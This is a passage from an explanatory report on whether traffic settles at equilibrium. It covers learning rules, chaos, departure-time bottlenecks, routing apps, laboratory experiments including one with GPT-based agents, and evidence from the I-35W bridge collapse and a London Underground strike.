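Because the rule has the three-day cycle in the last row, it also has cycles of every other length, by a theorem of Li and Yorke about continuous rules on an interval. The theorem also shows that the rule is chaotic, in the sense that uncountably many starting points have paths that, compared in pairs, repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then move apart again. Chotibut and colleagues prove that such chaos always appears for large enough a, unless the equilibrium split is exactly half and half. Most paths can still look regular when a rule is chaotic in this sense. The three-day cycle in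 the table attracts nearby paths strongly, and a small deviation from it shrinks to about 1 per cent of its original size in three days.

Two identical roads do not produce chaos. Above the limit, traffic approaches a two-day cycle from almost every starting split between the roads. As a grows, nearly everyone uses the same road each day and switches to the other the next day.

In all these cases, the average share over time is exactly the equilibrium share. The difference between the two running totals is the sum of all the daily time differences, and Chotibut and colleagues show that it stays bounded. The daily differences must therefore average zero, so the share on road 1 averages one third. Monthly averages from a traffic counter could thus match the equilibrium perfectly even if traffic swung widely every day. Travel times would reveal the swings, because the average trip takes 20 minutes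 plus 45 times the variance of the share.

The limit also depends on the number of drivers. If 6,000 drivers used the same two roads, the equilibrium would still put a third of them on road 1, but any change in the shares would affect travel times twice as much. With rh at 0.1, 3,000 drivers reach the equilibrium in two days, but 6,000 would be exactly at the limit. Chotibut and colleagues call this a carrying capacity. They extend their results to many routes, polynomial costs and large finite populations.

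In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove similar results for other standard methods, including projected gradient descent, which the k-rule at the start of this section uses. In symmetric networks where travel time rises with the p-th power of traffic, travel time, averaged over days, can reach 2^p times the optimum. With two identical roads, this happens if all drivers switch roads together every day. For a fourth power, each trip would take 16 times as long as with an even split. Piliouras and colleagues acknowledge that convergence returns if drivers scale their steps down to match the largest possible congestion, but they object that such drivers would hardly react to the delays they experience.

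Local stability still implies global stability for logit choice on two roads, but not for every learning rule. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) studies a wider family of rules that also respond to accumulated travel times, and finds games in which a stable Nash equilibrium and chaos coexist. In these games, small disturbances die out, but some larger ones lead to permanent irregular motion.

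Forgetting makes the equilibrium easier to upset, but it can make the outcome more predictable. In their 2022 paper, Bielawski and colleagues prove that the critical value of a falls as drivers forget more. If drivers become very sensitive to costs, the system is chaotic when they forget little and approaches a two-day cycle when they forget a lot. For an equilibrium share of one third, the switch from chaos to the cycle comes when drivers forget half of their accumulated experience each day. If they remember only yesterday, r must be below about 0.09 for the equilibrium on the two roads to be stable. As r grows far beyond that, their behaviour approaches that of drivers who all take yesterday's quicker road and so switch roads every day.

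### Routes that drivers forget or never try

In these models, drivers can forget old travel times but never that a route exists. But in *Endogenous Information in Routing Games* (Alqithami, 2026), each driver can remember only a few routes, and a new one may displace the one used longest ago. A navigation service may also suggest routes, and the driver chooses among the remembered and suggested routes by a logit rule. Alqithami defines a "Forgetful Wardrop Equilibrium" as a state in which traffic and the distribution of memories reproduce each other, and proves that one exists. Proving that it is unique and stable may require strong assumptions.

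The simpler case, in which drivers remember only their last route, is equivalent to logit choice with a fixed weight for each route and has a unique equilibrium. Each weight depends on how often the service suggests that route. On the two roads, if road 2 has twice the weight of road 1, this equilibrium is the Wardrop split for any r. But Alqithami cautions that uniqueness doesn't guarantee convergence from day to day. If drivers with these weights respond to yesterday's travel times, each day's deviation is −10r times the one before, so the equilibrium is unstable when r exceeds 0.1.

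Better memory can also make everyone's trips longer on average. Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes and another takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers using it. If everyone remembers both, they all use the second road and take 60 minutes. If half of them forget the second road, they take 60 minutes on the first while the other half take 30 on the second, an average of 45. Alqithami proves that suitable travel-time functions produce this paradox on any network with at least two routes between the same two places.

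Other drivers know that a route exists but have never tried it. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, 2026) considers travellers who start with beliefs about delays, observe only the roads they use, and experiment when the expected benefit to later trips is worth the risk. In one example, route A causes an hour's delay with a probability equal to the share of travellers using it, and route B always causes half an hour's delay. Everyone initially believes that A causes a delay three times out of four. If travellers value the next trip less than a third as much as today's, they all use B for ever and never learn A's true delay. With nobody using it, A would have no delay, so this state fails even the weak form of the deviation test.

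More patient travellers do try A. Fudenberg and He prove that, on general networks, steady-state traffic approaches the set of Wardrop equilibria as travellers become more patient and commute for longer. In the example, the share on A approaches one half. In a steady state, newcomers replace the travellers who leave and total flows stay constant. The theorem doesn't establish whether traffic that starts outside a steady state will reach one.

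## Which traffic equilibria pass the deviation test but fail the others?

On the two roads, travel times depend only on how many drivers choose each road. When cars queue, travel times also depend on timing, because a driver delays only the people behind, and a queue can remain after the decisions that created it. Two models with queues have equilibria in which no driver gains by changing their own choice, but traffic may never settle at them. In one model, drivers choose when to set off for work, and in the other, an app redirects them during the trip.

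### Choosing when to set off

The economist William Vickrey proposed the standard model of rush-hour timing in 1969. All drivers pass through one bottleneck, such as a bridge, and all want to reach work at the same moment. The bottleneck can't let them all through at once, so anyone who wants to avoid the queue must arrive early or late. The cost of reaching work at time t is

C(t) = Q(t) + β × (minutes early) + γ × (minutes late),

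where Q(t) is the time spent queueing. The penalties β and γ are measured in minutes of queueing, and β is below 1 because drivers would rather be early at work than sit in a queue for equally long.

Suppose 600 identical drivers use a bottleneck that lets through five cars a minute, so the rush hour lasts 120 minutes. Let β be 0.5 and γ be 2, which are typical values according to *Stable day-to-day dynamics for departure time choice* (Jin, 2018). If the rest of the trip takes no time, the equilibrium is as follows.

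| Reaches work | Sets off | Minutes queueing | Cost of being early or late | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 minutes early | 96 minutes before the desired time | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| 60 minutes early | 78 minutes before | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| On time | 48 minutes before | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| 12 minutes late | 12 minutes before | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| 24 minutes late | 24 minutes after | 0 | 48 | 48 |

The queue grows by half a minute for every minute closer to the desired time, which exactly cancels the benefit of being less early. After the desired time, it shrinks by two minutes for every minute of lateness. A driver who arrived before or after all the others would avoid the queue but have a cost above 48. The equilibrium therefore passes the weak form of the deviation test, but it fails the strict form because every arrival time within the two hours has the same cost.

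### Why drivers may not find these times

Iryo found in 2008 that drivers who follow Smith's rule may never reach the departure time equilibrium. In *Stability analysis of a departure time choice problem with atomic vehicle models*, Satsukawa, Wada and Iryo (2024) trace this to the penalty for missing the desired time. The penalty falls until that time and rises after it, so costs aren't monotone.

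Suppose that 50 drivers who would have been early set off later and arrive late instead. Everyone who sets off between their old and new times now gets through ten minutes sooner. Those who arrive early save ten minutes of queueing but reach work ten minutes earlier still, so they gain the equivalent of only five minutes of queueing. Those who arrive late save ten minutes of both queueing and lateness, which is equivalent to 30 minutes of queueing. The average gain is half as large in the period the 50 drivers left and the period they joined, because the reduction in queueing builds up over the first and disappears over the second. The average gain is therefore 2.5 minutes in the period they left and 15 minutes in the period they joined, which gives other drivers a reason to make the same move.

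Shifts among early departure times don't have this effect, but the costs don't counteract them either. The monotonicity sum is exactly zero for these shifts, as it is in rock-paper-scissors with equal wins and losses.

The equilibrium is also unstable under other rules. Iryo (2019) proved that it isn't even Lyapunov stable under the replicator equation. Guo, Yang and Huang (2018) proved a lack of stability for five rules, including Smith's and the projection rule. These proofs use continuous time, so large daily steps don't cause the instability.

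De Palma had already simulated four rules in 2000 and often found oscillations. A logit rule did converge to a stochastic user equilibrium when influences outside the model were large enough relative to queueing and bad timing. Bar-Gera, Boyles and Ravner (2026), in *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity*, call this paradoxical because convergence is easiest when travellers care least about the costs that define the equilibrium.

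### Drivers who differ

Identical drivers are interchangeable, and each is indifferent among all the times in the rush hour. Bar-Gera and colleagues suspected that this caused the instability, so they let the penalties vary between drivers. They number the drivers so that the earliness penalty β rises and the lateness penalty γ falls, so those who mind being early the least mind being late the most. This pattern would arise if people differed mainly in how much they value time at home, because someone who values it highly loses more by leaving too early and less by staying too long.

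In their example, β runs evenly from 0.01 to 0.91 and γ from 3 down to 1.2. As before, there are 600 drivers and the bottleneck lets through 300 an hour. The first driver reaches work about 95 minutes early and the last about 25 minutes late, and the driver who arrives on time queues for about 35 minutes.

The equilibrium follows from a condition on the slope of the queue. If n(t) is the driver who arrives at time t, then

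Q′(t) = β(n(t)) before the desired time,
Q′(t) = −γ(n(t)) after it.

So at each driver's own arrival time, the change in queueing time exactly cancels the change in that driver's penalty. Bar-Gera and colleagues prove that drivers must arrive in order of their numbers, without gaps. Only one starting time then lets the queue empty exactly as the last driver gets through, so there is only one equilibrium.

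This equilibrium passes even the strict form of the deviation test, because each driver has a single best arrival time. The folk theorem's proof that strict equilibria attract nearby states does not carry over to this case, because it requires every alternative to be worse by at least some fixed margin, and a slightly different arrival time is only slightly worse. In the example, an early driver who arrived six minutes before or after the best time would lose about eight seconds, while one who arrived one minute before or after it would lose about a fifth of a second.

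### The bump that doesn't shrink

Bar-Gera and colleagues consider every day-to-day process that meets two conditions:

- Drivers set off in the same order every day.
- Each driver looks at the queue just experienced. If arriving slightly earlier would have been cheaper, the driver sets off earlier the next day or makes no change. If arriving slightly later would have been cheaper, the driver sets off later or makes no change.

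Drivers can respond strongly or weakly, and some may respond more than others. They need to know only whether the queue was growing or shrinking when they got through, and how they feel about being early or late.

Suppose that one morning the queue is too long for drivers who reach work between 60 and 30 minutes early. The excess is largest, at three minutes, for those who arrive 45 minutes early. A driver who arrives 50 minutes early, when the excess is still growing, would have done better to arrive a little earlier, and so sets off earlier the next day. But the drivers around them in the queue do the same, so they all keep their places. The bottleneck still lets through five cars a minute, so everyone reaches work at the same time as before, and the driver just queues for longer. A driver who arrives 40 minutes early, when the excess is shrinking, sets off later, still arrives at the same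 time and queues for less.

The excess therefore grows on the rising side and shrinks on the falling side, so the bump moves towards earlier arrivals. If everyone adjusts continuously and equally strongly, the bump keeps its height as it moves, at least until it nears the start of the rush hour.

The general proof uses the same idea. Let e(t) be the difference between today's queueing time and the equilibrium queueing time for someone who arrives at t. At equilibrium the slope of each driver's cost is zero at that driver's own arrival time, so today the slope is e′(t). The second condition then becomes

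(tomorrow's Q(t) − today's Q(t)) × e′(t) ≥ 0.

The deviation from equilibrium must be rising just before t*, the earliest time at which it is largest. If the queue at t* is too long, the queue just before t* therefore can't be shorter the next day. Because the queueing time is a continuous function of t, the queue at t* can't be shorter either. If the queue at t* is too short, the same argument shows that it can't get longer. The largest deviation therefore never shrinks, and no process in the class converges to the equilibrium from any other queue profile, however close.

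Bar-Gera and colleagues call the equilibrium unstable for this reason. In this report's terms, they prove that it isn't attracting. They don't prove that deviations grow, and in the travelling bump example the largest deviation stays the same size.

They chose this class because it seemed most likely to be stable, since drivers outside the bump don't react to it and the drivers are already in the correct order. They therefore expect less restricted processes to fail too, but haven't proved it. One weakness of the class is that its drivers never learn from their mistakes. A real commuter who set off earlier several days in a row and still reached work at the same time might stop trying.

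### Processes that do converge

Jin pointed out that a list of unstable processes doesn't rule out a stable one, and then constructed a stable process. In Jin's model, drivers choose an arrival time first and work backwards to a departure time, as people with fixed appointments often do. They look for arrival times that have a lower penalty for being early or late and at which the bottleneck has spare capacity. There is no queue at those times, so a driver who switches to one would be no worse off under current traffic conditions.

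Suppose the 600 identical drivers start evenly spread between 144 minutes early and 36 minutes late. Just over three cars a minute then pass the bottleneck, and nobody queues. Drivers at both ends move into the spare capacity nearer the desired time, until the bottleneck is at capacity from 96 minutes early to 24 minutes late. Jin compares the process to filling a V-shaped tube from the bottom.

Under a separate rule, drivers choose departure times that balance their costs given the arrival times, so those who arrive closest to the desired time queue longest. Jin proves that the resulting equilibrium is stable.

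This doesn't contradict the result of Bar-Gera and colleagues, because in their model drivers reach work at the equilibrium times from the start and only the queue is wrong. In Jin's model the arrival times adjust, and the balancing rule sets the right queue for those times. The rule would remove a bump in the queue at once, whereas no process in the class Bar-Gera and colleagues consider can ever remove it. To follow the rule, drivers need to know much more than whether the queue was growing when they got through. Jin assumes they have complete information about the day's traffic and costs, and suggests they might get it from traffic services, other people or their own trials.

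Satsukawa and colleagues describe a later process, from Jin in 2021, that requires less of drivers, who move only to neighbouring departure times. Under this process, the equilibrium is locally stable as long as everyone sets off within the equilibrium rush hour.

Satsukawa and colleagues study finitely many identical drivers. There may be no exact Nash equilibrium in fixed departure times, so they look for one in which nobody can gain more than a small ε by changing theirs. They prove that from any starting point, some sequence of changes leads there, with drivers changing one at a time and each gaining by it. The sequence works because drivers can't delay anyone ahead of them, so once those at the front have settled, no one behind can disturb them. In the example, the first driver settles on leaving 96 minutes before the desired time, the next leaves six seconds later, and so on.

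On roads with a potential function, any sequence of switches that benefit the drivers who make them ends at an equilibrium. For the bottleneck, the proof shows only that some sequence of such switches does. Satsukawa and colleagues build a process that converges from any starting point by requiring the earliest driver to move to the right time and settled drivers to stay where they are. Real commuters would have no obvious reason to take turns in this way.

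Drivers can also settle down if they tolerate small losses. Bar-Gera and colleagues cite models in which such boundedly rational drivers do so, but the resulting traffic may be far from the equilibrium.

### Changing route during the trip

Models of daily route choice assume that travel times adjust fully to one set of choices before drivers make the next. But a navigation app can redirect drivers while queues from earlier choices remain, so *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) models traffic and route choice as changing on the same time scale.

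In their model, the number of cars on each stretch of road changes by inflow minus outflow. Outflow rises with the number of cars but may have an upper limit, the road's capacity. At each junction, the shares of traffic taking the different exits follow the replicator equation, so an exit's share grows if the quickest route from there to the destination takes less time than the average over the exits. This comparison uses current travel times, which may change before a driver reaches the roads ahead.

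Bianchin and Pasqualetti prove that the rest points of this system are exactly the Wardrop equilibria, apart from some unstable rest points where nobody uses a quicker exit. They also prove that each Wardrop equilibrium is Lyapunov stable. The proof adds a measure of how far the shares are from equilibrium to a measure of congestion. This sum can't rise, but it doesn't have to fall, so the equilibrium may not be attracting.

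Two parallel motorways illustrate the problem. Suppose each can let through 25 cars a minute, 50 cars a minute arrive, and both have long queues. If x is the share of arriving drivers who take motorway 1 and D is the number of minutes by which it is slower, then

dD/dt = 2(2x − 1)
dx/dt = −k x (1 − x) D.

The second equation is the earlier imitation rule, but with time measured in minutes instead of days. In this example, k is 0.01, the queues start equally long, and 60 per cent of drivers are initially heading for motorway 1.

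| Minutes elapsed | Share entering motorway 1 | Motorway 1's time minus motorway 2's (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 |
| 16 | 50% | 4 |
| 32 | 40% | 0 |
| 47 | 50% | −4 |
| 63 | 60% | 0 |

After 16 minutes the arriving drivers are split evenly, as they should be. But the extra cars that joined motorway 1 are still queueing there, so it is four minutes slower, and the app keeps sending people to motorway 2. By the time the queues are equal again, too many drivers are heading for motorway 2. The quantity

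kD²/2 − 2 ln x − 2 ln(1 − x)

stays constant throughout, so traffic returns to its starting point and the cycle repeats, like a pendulum without friction.

If more than 50 cars a minute arrived, the swings would also last for ever, and both queues would keep growing. The swings die out only if the inflow is below the joint capacity. With 49 cars a minute, the total queue would shrink until one motorway flowed freely. Extra cars would then drain faster, which would damp the swings. If both queues were 20 minutes long at first, it would take about 15 hours for one motorway to flow freely, much longer than any rush hour.

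Bianchin and Pasqualetti also compared their model with sensor data recorded on 6 March 2020 on two Southern California motorways, the SR60 and the I-10. They judged from the plotted curves that the model and the data agreed. One day's data can't show that apps caused the pattern, because demand also varies over a day and the simulation held it constant.

### Would a slower response help?

If the app reacted a hundred times more weakly to each minute of delay, traffic would still oscillate between the two motorways. Each swing would take ten times as long, and the difference in delay between the motorways would reach 40 minutes instead of four, because queues would have more time to build up before enough drivers changed route.

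As a remedy, Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose varying the speed of response with congestion. In their example, the reaction rate at a junction is the total amount by which travel times to the destination on the roads ahead exceed their equilibrium values. Roads at or below their equilibrium value add nothing. The app therefore reacts quickly when the roads ahead are much slower than at equilibrium, and not at all when none is slower. In a simulated network of seven links, traffic oscillated under a constant reaction rate but settled under this rule.

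They prove that the rule makes the equilibria locally stable if the outflow from each road is at least a fixed multiple of the travel time from there to the destination. This condition fails on a full motorway, where the queue can keep growing while the outflow stays at 25 cars a minute. On the two motorways above, the rule would change the timing of the swings but not end them, because a given difference in travel time would produce the same reaction rate whichever motorway was slower. The rule also requires someone to know the equilibrium travel times in advance.

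A result from 2013 supports slowness more directly. Como, Savla and colleagues (2013), in *Stability analysis of transportation networks with multiscale driver decisions*, study drivers who have preferences among whole routes and also respond to congestion they see at junctions. They may take a detour round a jam today without changing their usual route. They revise their preferences at a rate η, according to

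rate of change of preferences = η × (preferred split at current travel times − current preferences).

The preferred split allows for perception errors, as in logit choice. Como and colleagues prove that traffic ends up near a perturbed equilibrium, and that the remaining distance goes to zero as η goes to zero. As the perception errors also go to zero, the perturbed equilibrium approaches the Wardrop equilibrium.

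The proof separates the two time scales. If preferences change slowly enough, traffic settles into the flows they imply before they change much. Travel times then respond almost immediately relative to the pace of preferences, as in ordinary models of daily route choice. Beckmann's integral, with an added term for the errors, falls until preferences are close to equilibrium.

The first step requires traffic to settle when preferences are fixed. Como and colleagues ensure this by assuming that outflow always rises with the number of cars and that the network can carry more than the inflow. With a fixed 60 to 40 split between the two full motorways, traffic wouldn't settle, because the queue on motorway 1 would grow without limit. Slowing the imitation rule can't help there, because the queues never reach a steady length, however slowly drivers react.

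Slow revision isn't always necessary either. When Como and colleagues simulated several networks with η between 0.01 and 100, traffic converged to the perturbed equilibrium every time. This may be partly because their rule moves drivers towards a definite split, and the gap between that split and the drivers' current preferences acts like friction. Under imitation, the shares keep moving in the same direction as long as one route is slower.

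Suppose that on the two motorways, a twentieth of drivers' preferences are revised each minute towards the logit split, with r equal to 0.2 per minute. The swings would again last about an hour, but their size would halve roughly every 28 minutes. This difference comes only from the drivers' rule, since the equilibrium and the queues are the same as before.

*Stability of transportation networks under adaptive routing policies* (2015) likewise finds that satellite navigation need not destabilise traffic. In its model, drivers choose their route again at every junction, and the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if the network's shape and travel-time functions meet certain conditions. For more restricted networks, modelled on travel patterns in Singapore, small deviations die out exponentially.

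### What the deviation test holds fixed

The deviation test measures what one driver would gain by changing their choice if the queue stayed as it is. Drivers at the bottleneck make the same mistake of treating the queue as fixed. Each sets off earlier expecting yesterday's queue, but everyone else's response changes it. On the motorways, drivers respond to a queue formed by choices made over the past half hour, so their corrections come too late.

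The two equilibria fail for different reasons. At the bottleneck with identical drivers, costs aren't monotone, even if everyone adjusts smoothly and without delay. On the motorways, the problem is the delay between a change in inflow and its full effect on the queue. Travel time on each motorway never falls as the number of cars there rises, and the same imitation rule would bring traffic to equilibrium if travel times responded immediately to the split. An engineer could remove this delay by adding enough capacity to keep both motorways flowing freely, but extra capacity at Vickrey's bottleneck would only shorten the rush hour unless it removed the queue altogether.

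## Do real drivers settle at the equilibrium?

Researchers can't observe arbitrarily small disturbances or every possible starting point on real roads, so they look for rougher signs of stability. If no driver has a reason to leave the equilibrium, all used routes should take about the same time. If the equilibrium is locally stable, traffic should return to it after a temporary shock. If it is globally stable, traffic should reach the same flows from very different starting conditions, as long as the roads and the demand for travel stay the same.

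These signs can mislead. Travel times may be equal on average but far apart on any given day, a slow recovery can look like no recovery, and traffic may settle at a new level because people make different trips. In a laboratory, researchers can at least fix the demand and the travel-time formulas.

### Two unequal roads in the laboratory

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, ran twelve sessions at the University of Bonn. In each session, 18 people, mostly students, chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. With n drivers on a road, the trip took

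main road: 6 + 2n
side road: 12 + 3n.

Participants earned more money for shorter trips. In six sessions they learned only their own travel time after each round, and in the other six they also learned the time on the other road.

With 12 drivers on the main road and six on the side road, every trip takes 30 units of time. A driver who switched from the main road would take 33, and one who switched from the side road would take 32, so the equilibrium is strict. But there are 18,564 ways to choose the six drivers for the side road, and participants had no way to agree on one.

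On average, they came very close to the equilibrium. The median number on the side road was six in every session, and the mean was 5.98 in the first set of sessions and 6.06 in the second. Averaged over all rounds, the travel times on the two roads therefore differed by about 1 per cent or less.

However, the split never settled. The standard deviation of the number of drivers on the side road was between 1.53 and 1.94, and four or five people changed roads in a typical round. Each extra driver on the side road makes it five units slower relative to the main road, so in a typical round one road was eight to ten units slower than the other. Whenever the split was not 12 to 6, somebody could have gained by switching.

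This rules out convergence of the daily split within 200 rounds, but it doesn't show that the equilibrium is unstable. An equilibrium can be stable for drivers' probabilities while the daily count keeps fluctuating. If all 18 drivers independently took the side road with probability 1/3 every day, the number there would keep varying with a standard deviation of 2. The observed swings were smaller than that, whereas drivers who all overreacted to the previous day's travel times would produce larger ones. Habit could explain the smaller swings, since people who usually take the same road add little variation, and four participants never changed roads.

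The accurate average is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the average share also equals the equilibrium share in some models where traffic swings chaotically. The sessions also didn't test starting points far from the equilibrium, because participants chose their own roads from the first round and knew that the main road was quicker if both carried the same number of drivers.

Selten and colleagues rejected the equilibrium in which everyone randomises with the same probability. It predicts an average of 5.72 drivers on the side road and 72 per cent more road changes than they observed. About 44 per cent of participants tended to change roads after a slow trip, 14 per cent after a quick one, and the rest showed no strong tendency. Those who left a quick road may have expected others to crowd onto it. On average, people who changed roads more often earned less.

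Such differences need not exist at the start. In a simulation by Selten and colleagues, 18 identical players chose among four strategies, including the two opposite reactions to bad trips, and became more likely to repeat strategies that had worked well. Many of them came to specialise in one strategy. The simulation matched the experiment on six statistics, but only for one of the 12,100 combinations of initial tendencies tested.

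### People and identical agents

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a more recent experiment with two identical roads. The 240 participants, recruited online, played 40 rounds in twelve groups of 20. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times. The other six received a tip naming the less crowded road and a warning that many others might switch to it.

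The average trip took 62.0 minutes in the first six groups and 61.8 in the others. The average would have been 62.0 if every driver had chosen a road by coin toss each morning, so a nearly even split between identical roads is not evidence that traffic tends towards the equilibrium. The Bonn experiment is more informative because coin tosses would not have produced the equilibrium there. They would have put about nine drivers on each road, and trips would have taken 24 units on one road and 39 on the other.

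Some participants regularly took the road that had been less crowded the day before, and others regularly avoided it. These tendencies persisted from the first half of a session to the second (with correlations of 0.73 and 0.81), so participants weren't choosing at random. The tendencies roughly cancelled out across the group.

Ezaki and colleagues also ran the game with 50 AI agents, all using the same GPT model. Without any traffic report, about 99 per cent of the agents changed roads every day, the swing that arises when everyone takes the road that was quicker the day before. The average trip took 96 minutes. With the tip and the warning, about 96 per cent of the agents crowded onto one road and stayed there, even when the runs continued for 100 rounds. Any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, so traffic can settle in a state that fails even the weak form of the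 deviation test.

Mixed groups provide better evidence of how people respond to a lasting imbalance. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents nearly always crowded onto one road. The people chose the other road 62 per cent of the time in rounds 2 to 5 and 95 per cent in rounds 31 to 40. They averaged 44 minutes per trip, while the agents averaged 80.

Across the mixed groups, people changed roads after 73 per cent of slow trips and 22 per cent of fast ones. In the all-human groups, the figures were about 46 and 41 per cent. So people move towards a road that is reliably quicker, but they hardly respond to small differences that may reverse the next day. This would bring traffic near the equilibrium without making it settle there exactly.

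### Drivers who anticipate others

Laboratory sessions compress months of commuting into an hour or two. *Cognitive Hierarchy in Day-to-day Network Flow Dynamics* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses an online experiment in which 268 participants chose among three routes once per calendar day for 26 days. Flows oscillated widely, and the usual day-to-day models could not reproduce the oscillations.

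During the first 16 days, participants mostly left whichever route had been slowest the day before. But on six of those days, the second-quickest route gained more of them than the quickest. Shen and colleagues suggest that some participants avoided the quickest route because they expected others to choose it. They model this with levels of reasoning:

- Level-0 drivers expect yesterday's traffic to repeat itself.
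- Level-1 drivers think that everyone else is at level 0, predict where they will move, and respond to that prediction.
- Level-2 drivers expect a mixture of level-0 and level-1 drivers.

The table shows how far each version falls short of a perfect fit, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed choices. A model that predicted the exact share on each route every day would score zero.

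| Days fitted | Level 0 only | Levels 0 and 1 | Levels 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 9 | 42.2 | 27.3 | 14.8 |
| First 16 | 53.5 | 41.2 | 27.6 |
| All 25 after the start | 58.3 | 46.6 | 36.7 |

Adding two levels removes 65 per cent of the shortfall over nine days, but only 37 per cent over all 25. Shen and colleagues judged each version on the same days they used to fit it, and the versions with several levels had extra freedom in the starting flows. We also can't tell from the data how many people anticipate others, because the estimated share of level-0 drivers over 25 days is 90 per cent with two levels and 31 per cent with three.

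The fit is worst from day 17 onwards, when choices no longer seemed to depend on the previous day's traffic. After talking to some participants, Shen and colleagues suspect that people had given up predicting and were choosing at random. *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior* (2025) describes another experiment, in which 15 people chose routes for 160 rounds and at least six substantially changed their pattern of choices. The stability theorems assume a fixed adjustment process, but people may change how they adjust as they gain experience.

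*Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* (2026) finds that a daily learning model captures most of the variation in laboratory route counts when travellers commit to a route in advance. The model does less well when travellers receive information during the trip, perhaps because they then also learn within the day.

Anticipation can also create additional equilibria, meaning states where the process comes to rest. On the two roads of the running example, suppose that 1,800 level-0 drivers all use road 2 and 1,200 level-1 drivers all use road 1. Road 1 takes 22 minutes and road 2 takes 19. The level-0 drivers are already on the quicker road, so they stay. The level-1 drivers expect 3 per cent of all drivers to move to road 2 for every minute of difference, or 270 drivers in total. Road 1 would then take 19.3 minutes and road 2 would take 20.35, so the level-1 drivers stay too.

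But nobody moves, because the only drivers on road 1 are waiting for others to leave. They lose three minutes every day, much like the AI agents who were warned of a rush that didn't happen. Small disturbances to this state die out, although it is neither a Nash nor a Wardrop equilibrium. Under imitation, a Lyapunov stable rest point must be a Nash equilibrium, but the proof assumes people respond to current travel times and not to predictions.

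Shen and colleagues show that such states arise when drivers anticipate others too strongly. In the example, level-1 drivers would leave road 1 if they expected fewer than 67 drivers to move per minute of difference. The ordinary Wardrop equilibrium is still an equilibrium of the model. The model predicts the additional equilibria, but flows in the experiment didn't settle at any of them.

### The Minneapolis bridge

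The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, which carried about 140,000 vehicle trips a day, collapsed on 1 August 2007. Zhu and Levinson (2010), in *Traffic Flow and Road User Impacts of the Collapse of the I-35W*, compared how many vehicles entered five circles around the site during the morning peak. A week after the collapse, the counts had fallen by 67 per cent for the smallest circle, 25 per cent for the next and 6.5 per cent for the third. The counts for the two largest circles showed no notable change.

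Part of the fall was unavoidable, but drivers also stayed off nearby roads that had spare capacity. Traffic took about six weeks to stabilise after the shock, whereas it adapted almost at once to a planned closure of part of Highway 36 in the same region.

The replacement bridge opened on 18 September 2008. This came close to a natural test of global stability, because the network was almost the same as before the collapse but traffic started from a very different pattern. The number of vehicles entering the smallest circle doubled almost immediately and then remained fairly steady, below its old level. According to Guo and Liu, about 36,000 vehicles crossed the bridge during the morning peak in autumn 2006 and about 28,000 in autumn 2008, a fall of 22 per cent. Zhu and Levinson found that traffic eight months after the reopening was still 14 per cent lower than two years earlier.

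### The London Underground strike

A much shorter disturbance, a strike on 5 and 6 February 2014, closed 171 of the 270 London Underground stations for at least part of the time. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before and after the strike.

They included 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey every working day before the strike. Larcom and colleagues compared those who had to travel differently during the strike with those who didn't. On the last day of the data, the share making a new journey was 5.4 percentage points higher in the first group. Other ways of identifying who was affected give differences of 1.2 to 2.8 points. Larcom and colleagues consider these too low, because those methods count some affected commuters as unaffected.

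Most people therefore went back to their old journey, as local stability would suggest, but about one in 20 did not. The data end on 14 February, a week after normal service resumed, so some of those who switched may have returned later.

### Why some people did not go back

Changed demand may explain part of the missing bridge traffic. *The Fall and Rise of the I-35W Mississippi River Bridge* (streets.mn, 2012) reports that 46,000 daily river crossings disappeared after the collapse and only 20,000 reappeared after the reopening. During the 13 months without a bridge, some people may have found jobs, shops or homes that didn't require crossing the river. Zhu and Levinson report that the number of vehicles entering the circles fell by 5 to 7 per cent between October 2006 and October 2008. A general fall of that size would account for 1,800 to 2,500 of the 8,000 vehicles missing from the bridge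 in the morning peak.

Guo and Liu instead assumed that demand had not changed, and attributed the fall to drivers who ignore small time savings. In their model of the region's road network, drivers tolerate trips up to 10 per cent longer than the quickest one, and traffic on the bridge is 29 per cent lower than before the collapse. They tried several parameter combinations and kept the one that fitted best. The result shows only that this indifference could produce a fall of roughly the right size.

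The benefit of returning was small for many drivers. Zhu and Levinson estimate that the new bridge saved travellers a total of 3,500 hours a day, or a minute and a half for each trip that had used the old one. But drivers who stayed on their detours should have made those roads busier than in 2006, and traffic on I-94, the main alternative, was about the same. The general fall in traffic could have hidden some of these drivers. On Highway 36, traffic returned to within 6 per cent of its earlier level immediately after the planned closure. Indifference to small savings doesn't by itself explain why traffic recovered so differently on the two roads, but the bridge was also closed for longer, which gave people more time to change their habits.

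The network may also have several Wardrop equilibria. These could explain a lower count on the bridge only if they differed in their link flows and not just in their route flows, which can happen if traffic on some roads strongly affects travel times on others. Guo and Liu set this explanation aside because reliable formulas for such effects are rarely available for large networks, but they didn't rule it out.

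Changed demand is an unlikely explanation for the London results, because few people move house or change jobs within a week. Indifference could explain why commuters kept a new route, but not why those who had to travel differently during the strike afterwards spent about 1 per cent less time on their trips, relative to the others. This is about 20 seconds on an average trip of 32 minutes. If the one in 20 who switched accounted for the whole saving, their trips were shorter by more than six minutes on average.

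Larcom and colleagues conclude that many commuters had never found their best route. The London Underground map distorts distances, and the strike had a larger effect on people in areas where the distortion is greatest. Commuters on slow lines also seemed more likely to switch. Before the strike, passenger numbers could look steady even though some commuters would have gained by changing route. Like Fudenberg and He's impatient travellers, these commuters kept to their usual routes because they hadn't tried the alternative.

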